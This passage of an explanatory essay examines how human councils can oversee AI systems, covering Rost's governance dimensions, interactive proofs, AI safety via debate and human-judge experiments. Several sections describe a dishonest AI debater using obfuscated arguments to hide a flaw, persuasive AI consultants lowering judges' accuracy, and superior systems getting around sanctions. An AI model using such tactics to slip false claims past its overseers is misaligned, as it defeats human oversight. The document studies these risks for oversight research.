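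Philip Pettit focuses more on power than on reasons. He thinks people are free when nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, so a kindly master who never interferes still dominates his slave. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) says people control a state when their influence over it is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, the first three conditions mean that everyone has a share in the influence, it doesn't depend on someone else's goodwill, and it works.

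The council's veto is effective because no plan can proceed without its approval. It is independent of the hospital only if the hospital cannot dismiss members for refusing. It does nothing for the 65 patients individually unless they or their families can appeal to the council or have some say in who sits on it. Otherwise, the patients also depend on the goodwill of the council's seven members.

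### Rost's six dimensions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these theories all assume, without saying so, that citizens' minds are roughly comparable to the minds of those who govern them. Unless that is true, he argues, citizens cannot assess a justification, contest a decision or judge an authority's record. To find out what happens when the assumption fails, Rost sets out six conditions for any artificial system in a governing role and treats failure on any one as disqualifying. He first applies each condition to an existing institution, then all six to a hypothetical superintelligent authority.

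| Dimension | What it requires | Existing institution | Failure in the superintelligent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for authority | Risk scores in sentencing | Structural; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to overseers, sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
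| Non-domination | The governed can contest its power | European Commission | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot | EU early warning system | Structural; better design may fix it |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural; better design may fix it |

The existing institutions work, imperfectly, because their overseers can judge them. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. A Roman dictator had a six-month limit and peers who expected him to respect it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Rost adds that emergency powers tend to spread when such pressures weaken. National governments, a parliament and courts can all check the European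 Commission, though critics still find too little political contestation.

Other cases show how weak a formal check can be. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing with warnings attached, but could not compel the company to disclose how the score worked. Under the EU's early warning system, national parliaments holding a third of the allocated votes can make the Commission review a proposal, but not withdraw it. Twelve parliaments did this in 2012 over a proposed law on collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, without saying that the parliaments were right. After the 2008 crisis, governments added layers of financial supervision but left the Financial Stability Board without enforcement powers.

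The hypothetical authority is a system far more capable than any human institution, with binding power over a limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions control everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. The four structural failures therefore occur despite a limited mandate, an override and good intentions.

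Rost thinks institutional design can address two of the problems. The first is that the system's mandate is likely to grow, because legislatures will hand more work to a system that performs well, crises will tempt everyone to let it exceed its powers, and the borders between fields are blurred. Independent reviewers who enforce those borders could slow this growth. The second is that a single system is a single point of failure. Several systems checking each other could reduce that risk.

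Rost thinks two failures need new theory, one concerning public reasons and the other domination. He distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard work, but a diligent reader can follow it. Better tools might cure opacity but not incomprehensibility, and Rawls's theory does not say what could justify a decision to people who can never grasp the grounds for it. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, by replacing officials or narrowing their powers, but no reform of this kind helps if the domination comes from the capability gap itself.

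The bed plan looks more like the long judicial opinion. A person can read each of its 200 premises but can't hold them all in mind, so the problem is mostly opacity and lack of time. By contrast, the moral patterns that Zgliczyński-Cuber's ethical resonators might find could be incomprehensible. Rost says that if the problem is only opacity, the first of these two failures becomes a technical one.

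### Checks that rely on the same ability

Rost argues that separate checks start to fail together when an AI system is radically superior to its overseers. If they cannot evaluate its work, he says, they also cannot assess its justifications, hold it to account, or contest its decisions effectively. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still answer to legislators, and its leaders can be removed.

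Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of unsound plans. If they fail independently, 27 of every 1,000 unsound plans get past all three. If all three depend on the same ability to evaluate a plan, and that ability is missing in the same 30% of cases, 300 get past. A hospital that adds an ethics committee and an appeals panel to its council may gain very little if all three read the system's own summary.

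Rost's evidence for the claim is weaker than his reasoning. He examines each institution on one dimension, so the cases cannot show that the six dimensions normally vary independently. Only the central bank case makes a comparison within one institution, and it compares parts of accountability. He also defines the gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the checks, so the checks fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. The open question is whether a particular council has reached that point.

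Some checks need little understanding of the system's reasoning. The hospital can count deaths, ask rural doctors whether the plan has left out their patients, or stop using the system. Rost calls sanctions the most tractable part of accountability and worries mainly that a superior system could get around them. That is less of a concern with a system that only drafts plans. It is harder to dismiss his other worry, that overseers need measures of success but may lack the ability to judge whether those measures capture what matters. The council could count deaths, for example, and still not know whether the right patients had beds.

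### When the system only recommends

Rost's hypothetical system acts unless people override it, whereas a validating council must approve a plan before it can go ahead. If the members are confused, deadlocked or absent, the plan stops. This gives people more control, so Rost's conclusions about binding authority do not necessarily apply to such a council.

Rost thinks the line between informing a decision and making it holds in sentencing because judges can still form their own view of the defendant. How far this applies to a council depends on what the council does with its power. If it gives only formal approval, the system in practice makes the decision, even if its output is called a recommendation.

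*Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that an AI system exercising power is extremely unlikely to be a justified authority, even when its decisions are good, because handing self-government to one seems inconsistent with collective self-determination and perhaps with a society of equals. A council answers this objection only if it does some of the governing itself, though it can still use the system heavily. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff limits how far expertise can ground a duty to obey, but leaves room for expertise in designing institutions.

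A limited mandate and a power to revoke it answer Rost only if the council can use them, since his hypothetical case already includes both. An approval that covers only intensive-care beds and expires after 60 days is fairly easy to end, because it lapses without anyone having to prove a fault. But after the system has ranked every patient for a year, the doctors will be out of practice at doing it themselves, and revoking the mandate would leave the hospital with no way to allocate beds.

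David Hume made a similar point about citizens who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, whose only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reply, that people can bind themselves to avoid terrible consequences, as when they buy health insurance. So a council with no good alternative may still give valid approval, but it has little say over what it approves. For the council to keep its say, the hospital has to maintain and practise its old procedure, which takes staff time even when the system is working well.

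### What a bare veto is worth

Rost holds that a formal override is insufficient if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. A council that refuses plans at random changes outcomes but does not steer them in any particular direction. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* distinguishes influence that imposes a direction from "wayward" influence, and random refusals are of the second kind.

A council that can only veto has limited control, even if its judgement is good, because it can choose only between the system's plan and the fallback. Suppose the members would rate the fallback 3 out of 10 and the best possible plan 9. If the system offers a plan they would rate 4, they should approve it, and they may never learn that the better plan existed.

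One reply is that refusing takes less knowledge than deciding. Ranking 65 patients well requires getting many things right, but one serious flaw is enough to reject a ranking. Suppose, as before, that 50 of every 1,000 plans are unsound. The council members can recognise only one warning sign, such as a group of patients missing from the list, which appears in 40% of unsound plans and, because of harmless paperwork quirks, in 2% of sound ones. If they refuse every plan with that sign, they stop 20 unsound plans and 19 sound ones. This is worthwhile if carrying out an unsound plan does about as much harm as blocking a sound one. A council that knew nothing and refused everything would stop 50 unsound plans and 950 sound ones, which would be worthwhile only if carrying out an unsound plan did at least 19 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

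The reply therefore supports the council's veto, provided the members can spot some of the unsound plans, but it supports approval much less. When this council refuses a plan, the chance that the plan is unsound rises from 5% to 51%. When it approves one, the chance that the plan is sound rises only from 95% to 96.9%, because 30 of the 50 unsound plans show no warning sign. The members can have good grounds for refusing plans without being able to vouch for the ones they approve.

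Patients can refuse treatment without understanding medicine or justifying their choice, because they bear most of the consequences. A council doesn't have the same right. If it rejects an AI system's plan for allocating hospital beds, the consequences fall on the people waiting for beds, so how freely it may refuse depends on how bad the fallback is for them.

A council has more control over the outcome if it can do more than reject a plan. It could set the value weights before the system runs, require two or three plans built on different weights, and send a plan back with a specific objection. Members can do all of this without following the whole calculation, but they need to know what they want the hospital to value, and the daughter can fairly ask them to explain that in words she understands.

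## Mathematical results on how a weak checker can test a stronger one

A council that cannot follow the whole calculation behind a plan may still be able to test it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little time or computing power can check the work of someone with far more. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover claims that a statement is true. A weaker verifier questions the prover, checks some of the answers, and accepts or rejects the claim.

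Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness, here a property of the procedure rather than of a recommendation, means that no prover, however skilled or dishonest, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. These resemble a council's approval rate for sound plans and its detection rate for flawed ones. But a detection rate is an average over the plans a council happens to receive, while soundness must hold even for the best-disguised false claim and a prover that adapts to every question.

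*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses an example that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A system multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers and reports the resulting table. Repeating the work takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. The verifier can instead draw a random list of twenty zeros and ones, multiply the reported table by it, then multiply the second original table by the list and the first by the result, and compare the two answers. That takes 2,340 operations. A correct table always passes, but a table with even one wrong entry passes at most half the time, because the system must report the table before it knows the list. Repeating the check with five independent lists cuts the chance that a wrong table passes to at most 1 in 32, and the verifier doesn't need to know where the error is.

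### Accepting a claim after enough passed checks

Most of this theory treats the verifier as a computer program that never slips. Zhang and colleagues put a fallible person in that role, questioning a language model. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The reviewer fixes the claim, the records to check it against, the maximum number of rounds and the amount of evidence needed for acceptance.
2. The model presents its argument.
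3. In each round the reviewer asks for one detail, the model supplies it, and the reviewer checks it.
4. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim at once. If it passes, the evidence grows.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches the threshold, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

When claims are rejected by default, exhausting the reviewers does not help get a claim accepted. A council could also adopt this rule. Requests for clarification use up rounds without adding evidence, and a revised claim needs a new review.

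The amount of evidence in a passed check depends on two bounds. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check which the reviewer carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This assumes the worst case, in which every mistaken check lets the false claim through. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*r*. If the reviewer tolerates a probability δ of accepting a false claim, the threshold is 1/δ. For example, if *q* = 50%, *c* = 90% and δ = 5%, then *r* is 55% and the threshold is 20. Five passes bring the evidence to 19.9, so the reviewer needs a sixth.

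The first theorem caps the probability that the reviewer ever accepts a false claim at δ, whatever strategy the model uses. The proof treats the evidence like a gambler's stake, which each round either multiplies or wipes out. When the claim is false, the odds are at best fair, so a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bound holds even if the rounds are not independent, and the reviewer can stop at any point.

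For true claims the guarantee is weaker. Let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest model answers a question adequately. If *n* rounds are needed, a true claim passes with a probability of at least (*ac*)ⁿ. With *a* = 99%, *c* = 90% and six rounds, the theorem guarantees only 50%. The true figure may be higher, since a checking error does not always produce a false alarm.

So every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through and gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which a false claim passes a correctly executed check 20% of the time, and a reviewer who grows slightly more tired each round starts at 98.5% reliability:

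| Checks required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% |
| 11 | below 0.001% | 80.1% |
| 12 | below 0.001% | 78.0% |

If the reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, any number of checks from 2 to 11 will meet both targets. With less informative checks or a less reliable reviewer, there may be no such number.

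### Several small checks or one large one

A complete check of a claim can be less safe than several partial ones, because a person may not be able to carry it out reliably. In the table-multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues suppose that a reviewer who redoes the entire multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time. Done correctly, this check would be perfect, but the reviewer's mistakes could let through up to 6.2% of false results, above a 5% target. Five of Freivalds' random checks, which take the same total effort, let through at most 3.3% of false results and accept at least 91.1% of correct ones. Four checks would let through too many false results, and six would reject more than 10% of correct ones.

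This advantage depends on the paper's assumed numbers. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets, accepting 3.4% of false results and 96.6% of correct ones. Splitting a review helps only when the pieces are easier by enough to outweigh the reduced attention each one gets and the added chances of error. An expert may do better by reviewing the whole carefully once.

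Nobody has yet measured these reliabilities in people. The paper's simulations use one language model to question another, without the evidence rule, so they don't test the theorems. They do show that a reviewer's approval can stop indicating that an answer is correct when the questions get harder. On 198 science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct first answers that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave and stuck to, and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder set, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku followed the same routine but accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, because it could no longer check what it was reading.

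### Sampling the premises of the intensive-care plan

The intensive-care plan rests on 200 premises, and at ten minutes each the council has time for perhaps 20. Suppose the members draw premises at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and that a share *f* of the premises is false. If a member recognises a false premise with probability *c*, the chance that *n* draws expose at least one is

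1 − (1 − *cf*)ⁿ

| False premises | Share recognised on inspection | Chance that 20 checks expose one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 100% | 64% | 59 |
| 10 of 200 | 70% | 51% | 85 |
| 1 of 200 | 100% | 9.5% | 598 |
| 1 of 200 | 70% | 6.8% | 855 |

Twenty checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the members recognise 70% of the false premises they examine, those checks have about a 50% chance of exposing a plan with ten false premises, but they would rarely expose a plan with only one. Avoiding repeats helps only slightly, since 20 different premises would include the single false one 10% of the time. Making 598 checks would be pointless, because the council could read all 200 premises once in a third of the time.

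Zhang and colleagues find the same difficulty in checking a conference schedule that has to satisfy 100 requirements. A reviewer who executes 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passes in a row to accept the schedule at a 5% risk of error. A reviewer limited to 20 rounds would therefore reject even a flawless schedule.

Checking more premises also raises the chance of rejecting a plan whose premises are all true. If members wrongly fail a true premise 2% of the time and refuse the plan at the first failure, they would reject 33% of such plans after 20 checks and 82% after 85.

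Members should also follow their suspicions. A doctor who knows that the ward often miscopies kidney results may find in five minutes an error that random questions would miss all day. But nobody can prove in advance how often questions based on suspicion will find errors, especially when the system's answers influence those suspicions. The paper therefore combines directed questions with random ones and counts only the random ones toward the guarantee. In the conference example, a reviewer who asks a random question one time in five needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

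The more sensitive a plan is to false premises, the fewer it can contain before the council should worry. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that spot checks can verify a computation containing many human judgements if a small fraction of wrong judgements cannot change its result. The number of judgements the verifier has to check then depends mainly on the size of that fraction. The paper also cites a proof that no such shortcut works for all computations. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

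The plan contains both kinds of premise. A wrong kidney value mostly affects one patient's place in the ranking, whereas a wrong bed count affects everyone near the cut-off. The ranking is even more sensitive to the value weights. These ten weights make up 5% of the premises, so a plan that could tolerate errors in any 5% of its premises would produce the same ranking whatever the hospital valued, and no serious ethical recommendation does that. The council can therefore reasonably sample the 190 facts and forecasts, but it has to examine every value weight, which takes an hour and forty minutes at ten minutes each.

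### Debate: a rival system looks for the flaw

Random checks are slow because the council doesn't know where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to show where to look. Two systems, each with the sole goal of winning, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

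The board game Go provides a comparison. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play on to the end, the novice can count the score.

Suppose a system claims that 410 of a hospital's last 1,000 intensive-care patients died, and a rival says the number is wrong. The first system must say how many of the deaths were among the first 500 patients and how many were among the rest, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to 410. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false, and the rival picks it. The first system then has to split that group of 500 in the same way, and so on. After at most ten splits, only one patient is in dispute, so the judge can check a claim about 1,000 patients by checking these sums and reading one record.

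Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge who assesses a proposed answer without a debate can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A judge of a debate between perfect players can handle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

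The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge correctly decides the simple question at the end. In practice, debate also requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. The paper calls this its central claim and says it has to be tested in each setting. In the paper's small test, a program had to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. For human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%.

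Competition between two provers saves time and also lets a weak verifier check tasks that involve human judgement. Other theorems show that a weak verifier can check PSPACE problems with only one prover. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, those theorems need exactly defined tasks and no longer hold when some steps consist of asking a person for a judgement. With two competing provers, a fixed number of human judgements is enough under suitable assumptions, however long the argument. Someone checking an AI-drafted contract, for instance, would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

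Debate works only if the debaters can write out their reasoning so completely that people could check all of it, given enough patience. It can therefore help people judge the 200-premise plan, which is too long for them to check in full, but not a moral pattern that they could never follow, however long the explanation.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge of a debate has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. For a calculation of 1,024 steps, the judge needs to read only 13 bits (zeros or ones) to decide who is right. Ten identify the disputed step, one gives its claimed result and two give its inputs. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, reaching about 20 for an input of a million bits, and no procedure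 can do much better if the answer depends on the whole input.

This is far fewer than 598 random checks for one false premise. But the theorem again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the error. The paper leaves open what happens with realistic debaters, and how many questions a judge needs when the dispute involves human value judgements.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

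Real debaters are limited, and a dishonest one can exploit this. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. One of these assertions must be false. The honest debater knows this but cannot tell which one, so it picks a range at random, and the dishonest debater divides that range again.

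The same could happen with the intensive-care plan. Suppose a rival system notices that the survival forecasts add up to far more survivors than similar hospitals have ever had. Some of the forecasts must be too high. If the excess is spread thinly over dozens of patients, the rival may be unable to name one forecast that is clearly wrong, and a judge who insists on a specific error would approve the plan. Obfuscated arguments also turned up unprompted in Barnes's experiments.

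In the 2025 paper, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses a smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If it gets the direction right, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. The procedure repeats on that smaller claim, and a person judges the last one.

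Suppose there are ten smaller claims, one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover, because the prover can't locate the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can make such estimates with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts, because the effort grows exponentially with the number of parts.

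To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts cannot produce a large doubt about the whole. If two thirds of all studies support a drug, doubt about each favourable study would have to reach 25% before it could, in the worst case, overturn the majority. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all 200 of its premises to be true, 0.5% doubt about each is enough to make it certainly wrong in the worst case, because exactly one premise may always be false. The procedure rejects such unstable arguments even when they are correct. This bias is sensible if a hospital has a decent fallback, but can be harmful otherwise.

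### When the judge is wrong

All these results depend on someone answering the small questions at the end correctly. Random mistakes do little harm, because the judge can repeat the question. If each of seven council members is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. But if all seven make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one member. None of the theorems above protects against judges who are consistently wrong about the point at issue.

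Irving and colleagues saw from the start that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater may win by opening with a falsehood the judge is inclined to believe. They suggested taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training people, or at least learning which questions people cannot judge. They also asked whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and thought it was easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions.

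*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related criticism in discussing AI systems that do safety research. Existing procedures assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every piece of a problem, but some pieces of a hard problem are matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Breaking up the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. However, it is difficult to combine the judgements into an overall verdict when uncertainty about one piece is correlated with uncertainty about another. Ethical reviews are likely to have this difficulty, because a council that undervalues old people will undervalue them in every piece it examines.

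### Where ethics breaks the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues limit their theorems to claims that are definitely true or false, and explicitly exclude contested judgements. The theorems cover a claim about a patient's kidney result, but may not cover the claim that patients already in a bed deserve no extra consideration, since philosophers disagree about whether such a claim can be true or false. The council could replace it with a claim about itself, such as "we would accept this weight if we understood it". That claim is usually true or false, but the answer isn't recorded anywhere. The only way to find out is to help the members understand the weight and then ask them, which is the long process the checks were meant to shorten.

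The theory of debate avoids this problem by taking human judgement as the standard of correctness. The outcome is then meant to match what people would have concluded had they examined the whole argument. This should appeal to anyone who thinks that a considered human verdict helps to make a moral answer correct. But if moral truth is independent of what people think, a perfectly run debate could reproduce the judges' prejudice.

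The checks must also have known error rates. For a random draw from a list, *q* follows from simple arithmetic. The probability that a mistaken value weight goes unnoticed during an hour of questioning cannot be calculated this way, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a weight can be wrong. The reviewer's reliability is uncertain even for facts. The theorems require a minimum success rate that holds against any system, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a success rate averaged over people and tasks does not provide that minimum. Seeded cases would give a council such an average but not a guarantee, though even the average is far more than most reviewers have.

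Checking premises drawn from a list cannot reveal an omission, because the missing premise is not on the list. The conference organiser avoids this problem by writing the list of requirements before questioning the model. A council could do the same by requiring, for example, that the plan include every hospital in the district, which would expose the omission of the rural hospital. This works only for omissions that somebody foresees. Debate can also catch omissions that the council did not foresee, because a rival system can name the missing hospital and any member can confirm the omission in a minute. But the rival has to know about the hospital, and two systems trained on the same records may both have missed it.

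### The contrast with formal mathematics

Mathematics shows what review is like when the assumptions hold. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against fixed rules. The checker rejects any wrong step, however long the proof, so people can know that a proof is valid without trusting the model or following its reasoning. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

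The first version of the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the current authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. By contrast, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote one of the main theorems of their 2023 paper in Lean, which lets a computer check the proof but not whether human judges behave as the theorem assumes.

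A person still has to confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Zhang and colleagues warn that a computer can verify a formal claim that does not match the original claim in ordinary language. Mathematicians can usually check the match by reading a few definitions carefully, but for the hospital council this check would be most of the work. A proof assistant could prove that the ranking of 65 patients follows from the 200 premises, but the council would still have to find out whether the premises were true, whether it could accept the ten value weights, and whether anyone was missing from the list.

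## Experiments in which people judge the arguments of stronger AI systems

Researchers can't prove that people judge the last small question of a debate correctly, or that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so they test both by experiment. They pick questions with known answers, let AI systems argue in front of people who don't know the answers, and count how many of those people answer correctly. Most of the questions offer two answers, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

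### Why the early experiments hid a text

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages several thousand words long. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about such passages did not make judges more accurate. A year later Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge. Judges were then more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also hid the passage in 2024 and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. More persuasive consultants, who faced no equally persuasive opponent, had the opposite effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recount that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate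 as a result.

The hidden passage represented everything a stronger system knows and its judge doesn't, but it also made judging easier than it would normally be. Where debaters could cite verified quotations, even a judge with little skill could see when a single line refuted a debater who had misdescribed the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage of debate weakens once the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore probably came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weak AI models as judges, similarly found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see what the debaters saw.

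These experiments are relevant to a council that lacks information. For example, a rival system might quote the line in the hospital's files showing that the survival model was trained on data from much younger patients. The experiments are less relevant to a council that already has all 200 premises but cannot work out what they imply together.

### Six hundred words about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues released in October 2026, does without a hidden text. The debaters were two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and their advantage was simply that they knew more about the subject than the judges. The study analysed the judgements of 507 people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules.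 Each person took part in one session:

1. They chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at the speed of sound or faster.
2. They chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and then lost interest. They also gave their confidence from 0 to 100.
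3. They read a three-round debate of at most 600 words, or questioned a single consultant for three rounds.
4. They chose between specific statements again and gave their confidence.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
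| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 → 71 |

In the main debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. With a consultant, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, which is roughly what would happen if people accepted whichever answer the consultant defended.

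A final score of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is still close to guessing, since 92 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about one time in eleven. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards, and coin tosses would do that well less than one time in 500. So debate does seem to help people with questions like these, by about ten percentage points, but they still get about four in ten wrong.

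The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The main debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in four even if the two procedures were equally good. The gap is wider when measured by change, since the debate group gained 16 points and the consultancy group lost 2.5, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more room to rise.

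The starting scores are near 50% partly because the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, removing surplus responses at random where necessary. The average after debate also depends on this mix. In the main debate group, people who began with the true belief were right 70% of the time after the debate, and people who began with the false one were right 44% of the time. Debate raised the second group's accuracy more, but those people still finished below 50% in every arrangement tested. A council whose members all share a false belief should expect results closer to 44%.

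Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, based on a group that read a debate about one specific question and then answered another on the same topic. That group scored 58.4%, but guessing could easily explain the result, since the corrected p-value is 1.0 and the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. They also note that this score is almost the same as the main group's, but the data are compatible with anything from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide a range to show that the two are equal. If what people learn from a debate does not carry over, a council that hears a debate about one patient's forecast learns only about that patient.

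The confidence figures are more worrying for a council than the accuracy figures, because people's confidence rose most after a consultancy, which didn't make them more accurate. After a debate, confidence was still some guide to accuracy. Three quarters of the judgements that people held with a confidence of at least 85 were right, but these made up only 28% of the total.

### What a lone adviser does to people with opinions

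Council members usually have opinions about the matter in front of them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half who accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of them. They judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI model GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources.

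Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by seven points among sceptical people and by 6.9 points among people with mainstream views. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by about the same amount. The 15.2-point improvement that the paper's abstract gives for this group is the difference between their final accuracy with debate and with consultancy.

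Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right, so readers can treat the consultant's claim as a recommendation and the judge's agreement as approval.

| Judge agrees with the consultant | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing it | 62% | 39% |
| After hearing it | 84% | 63% |

The judges would have refused 61% of the wrong claims before the conversation, but refused 37% afterwards. Their sensitivity, measured by *d′* as it was earlier for the lax and careful councils, rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7. The consultant made them much more willing to accept claims, but hardly better at telling right claims from wrong ones. In 71 of the 140 sessions where a judge began with the right answer and the consultant was wrong, the judge gave up the right answer.

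If the judges in the debates were not biased towards yes or no, their accuracy of 70.1% corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.05. That is slightly better than the lax council's 0.8 and far below the careful council's 2.6. To match the careful council, the judges would need about 90% accuracy on an even mix of true and false claims.

A consultant that is wrong half the time is an unrealistic model of a system that a hospital would buy. That error rate makes the comparison with debate fair, because one side of a debate is always wrong, but a council's system argues for what it has concluded, and the members know that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied people in that position. They told 192 participants that an AI model, GPT-4, was correct most of the time but not always, and chose difficult questions on which its accuracy was 75%. Half the participants read the model's arguments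 for both answers before talking to it freely. Reading the arguments first improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall, so it presumably lowered their accuracy when the model was right.

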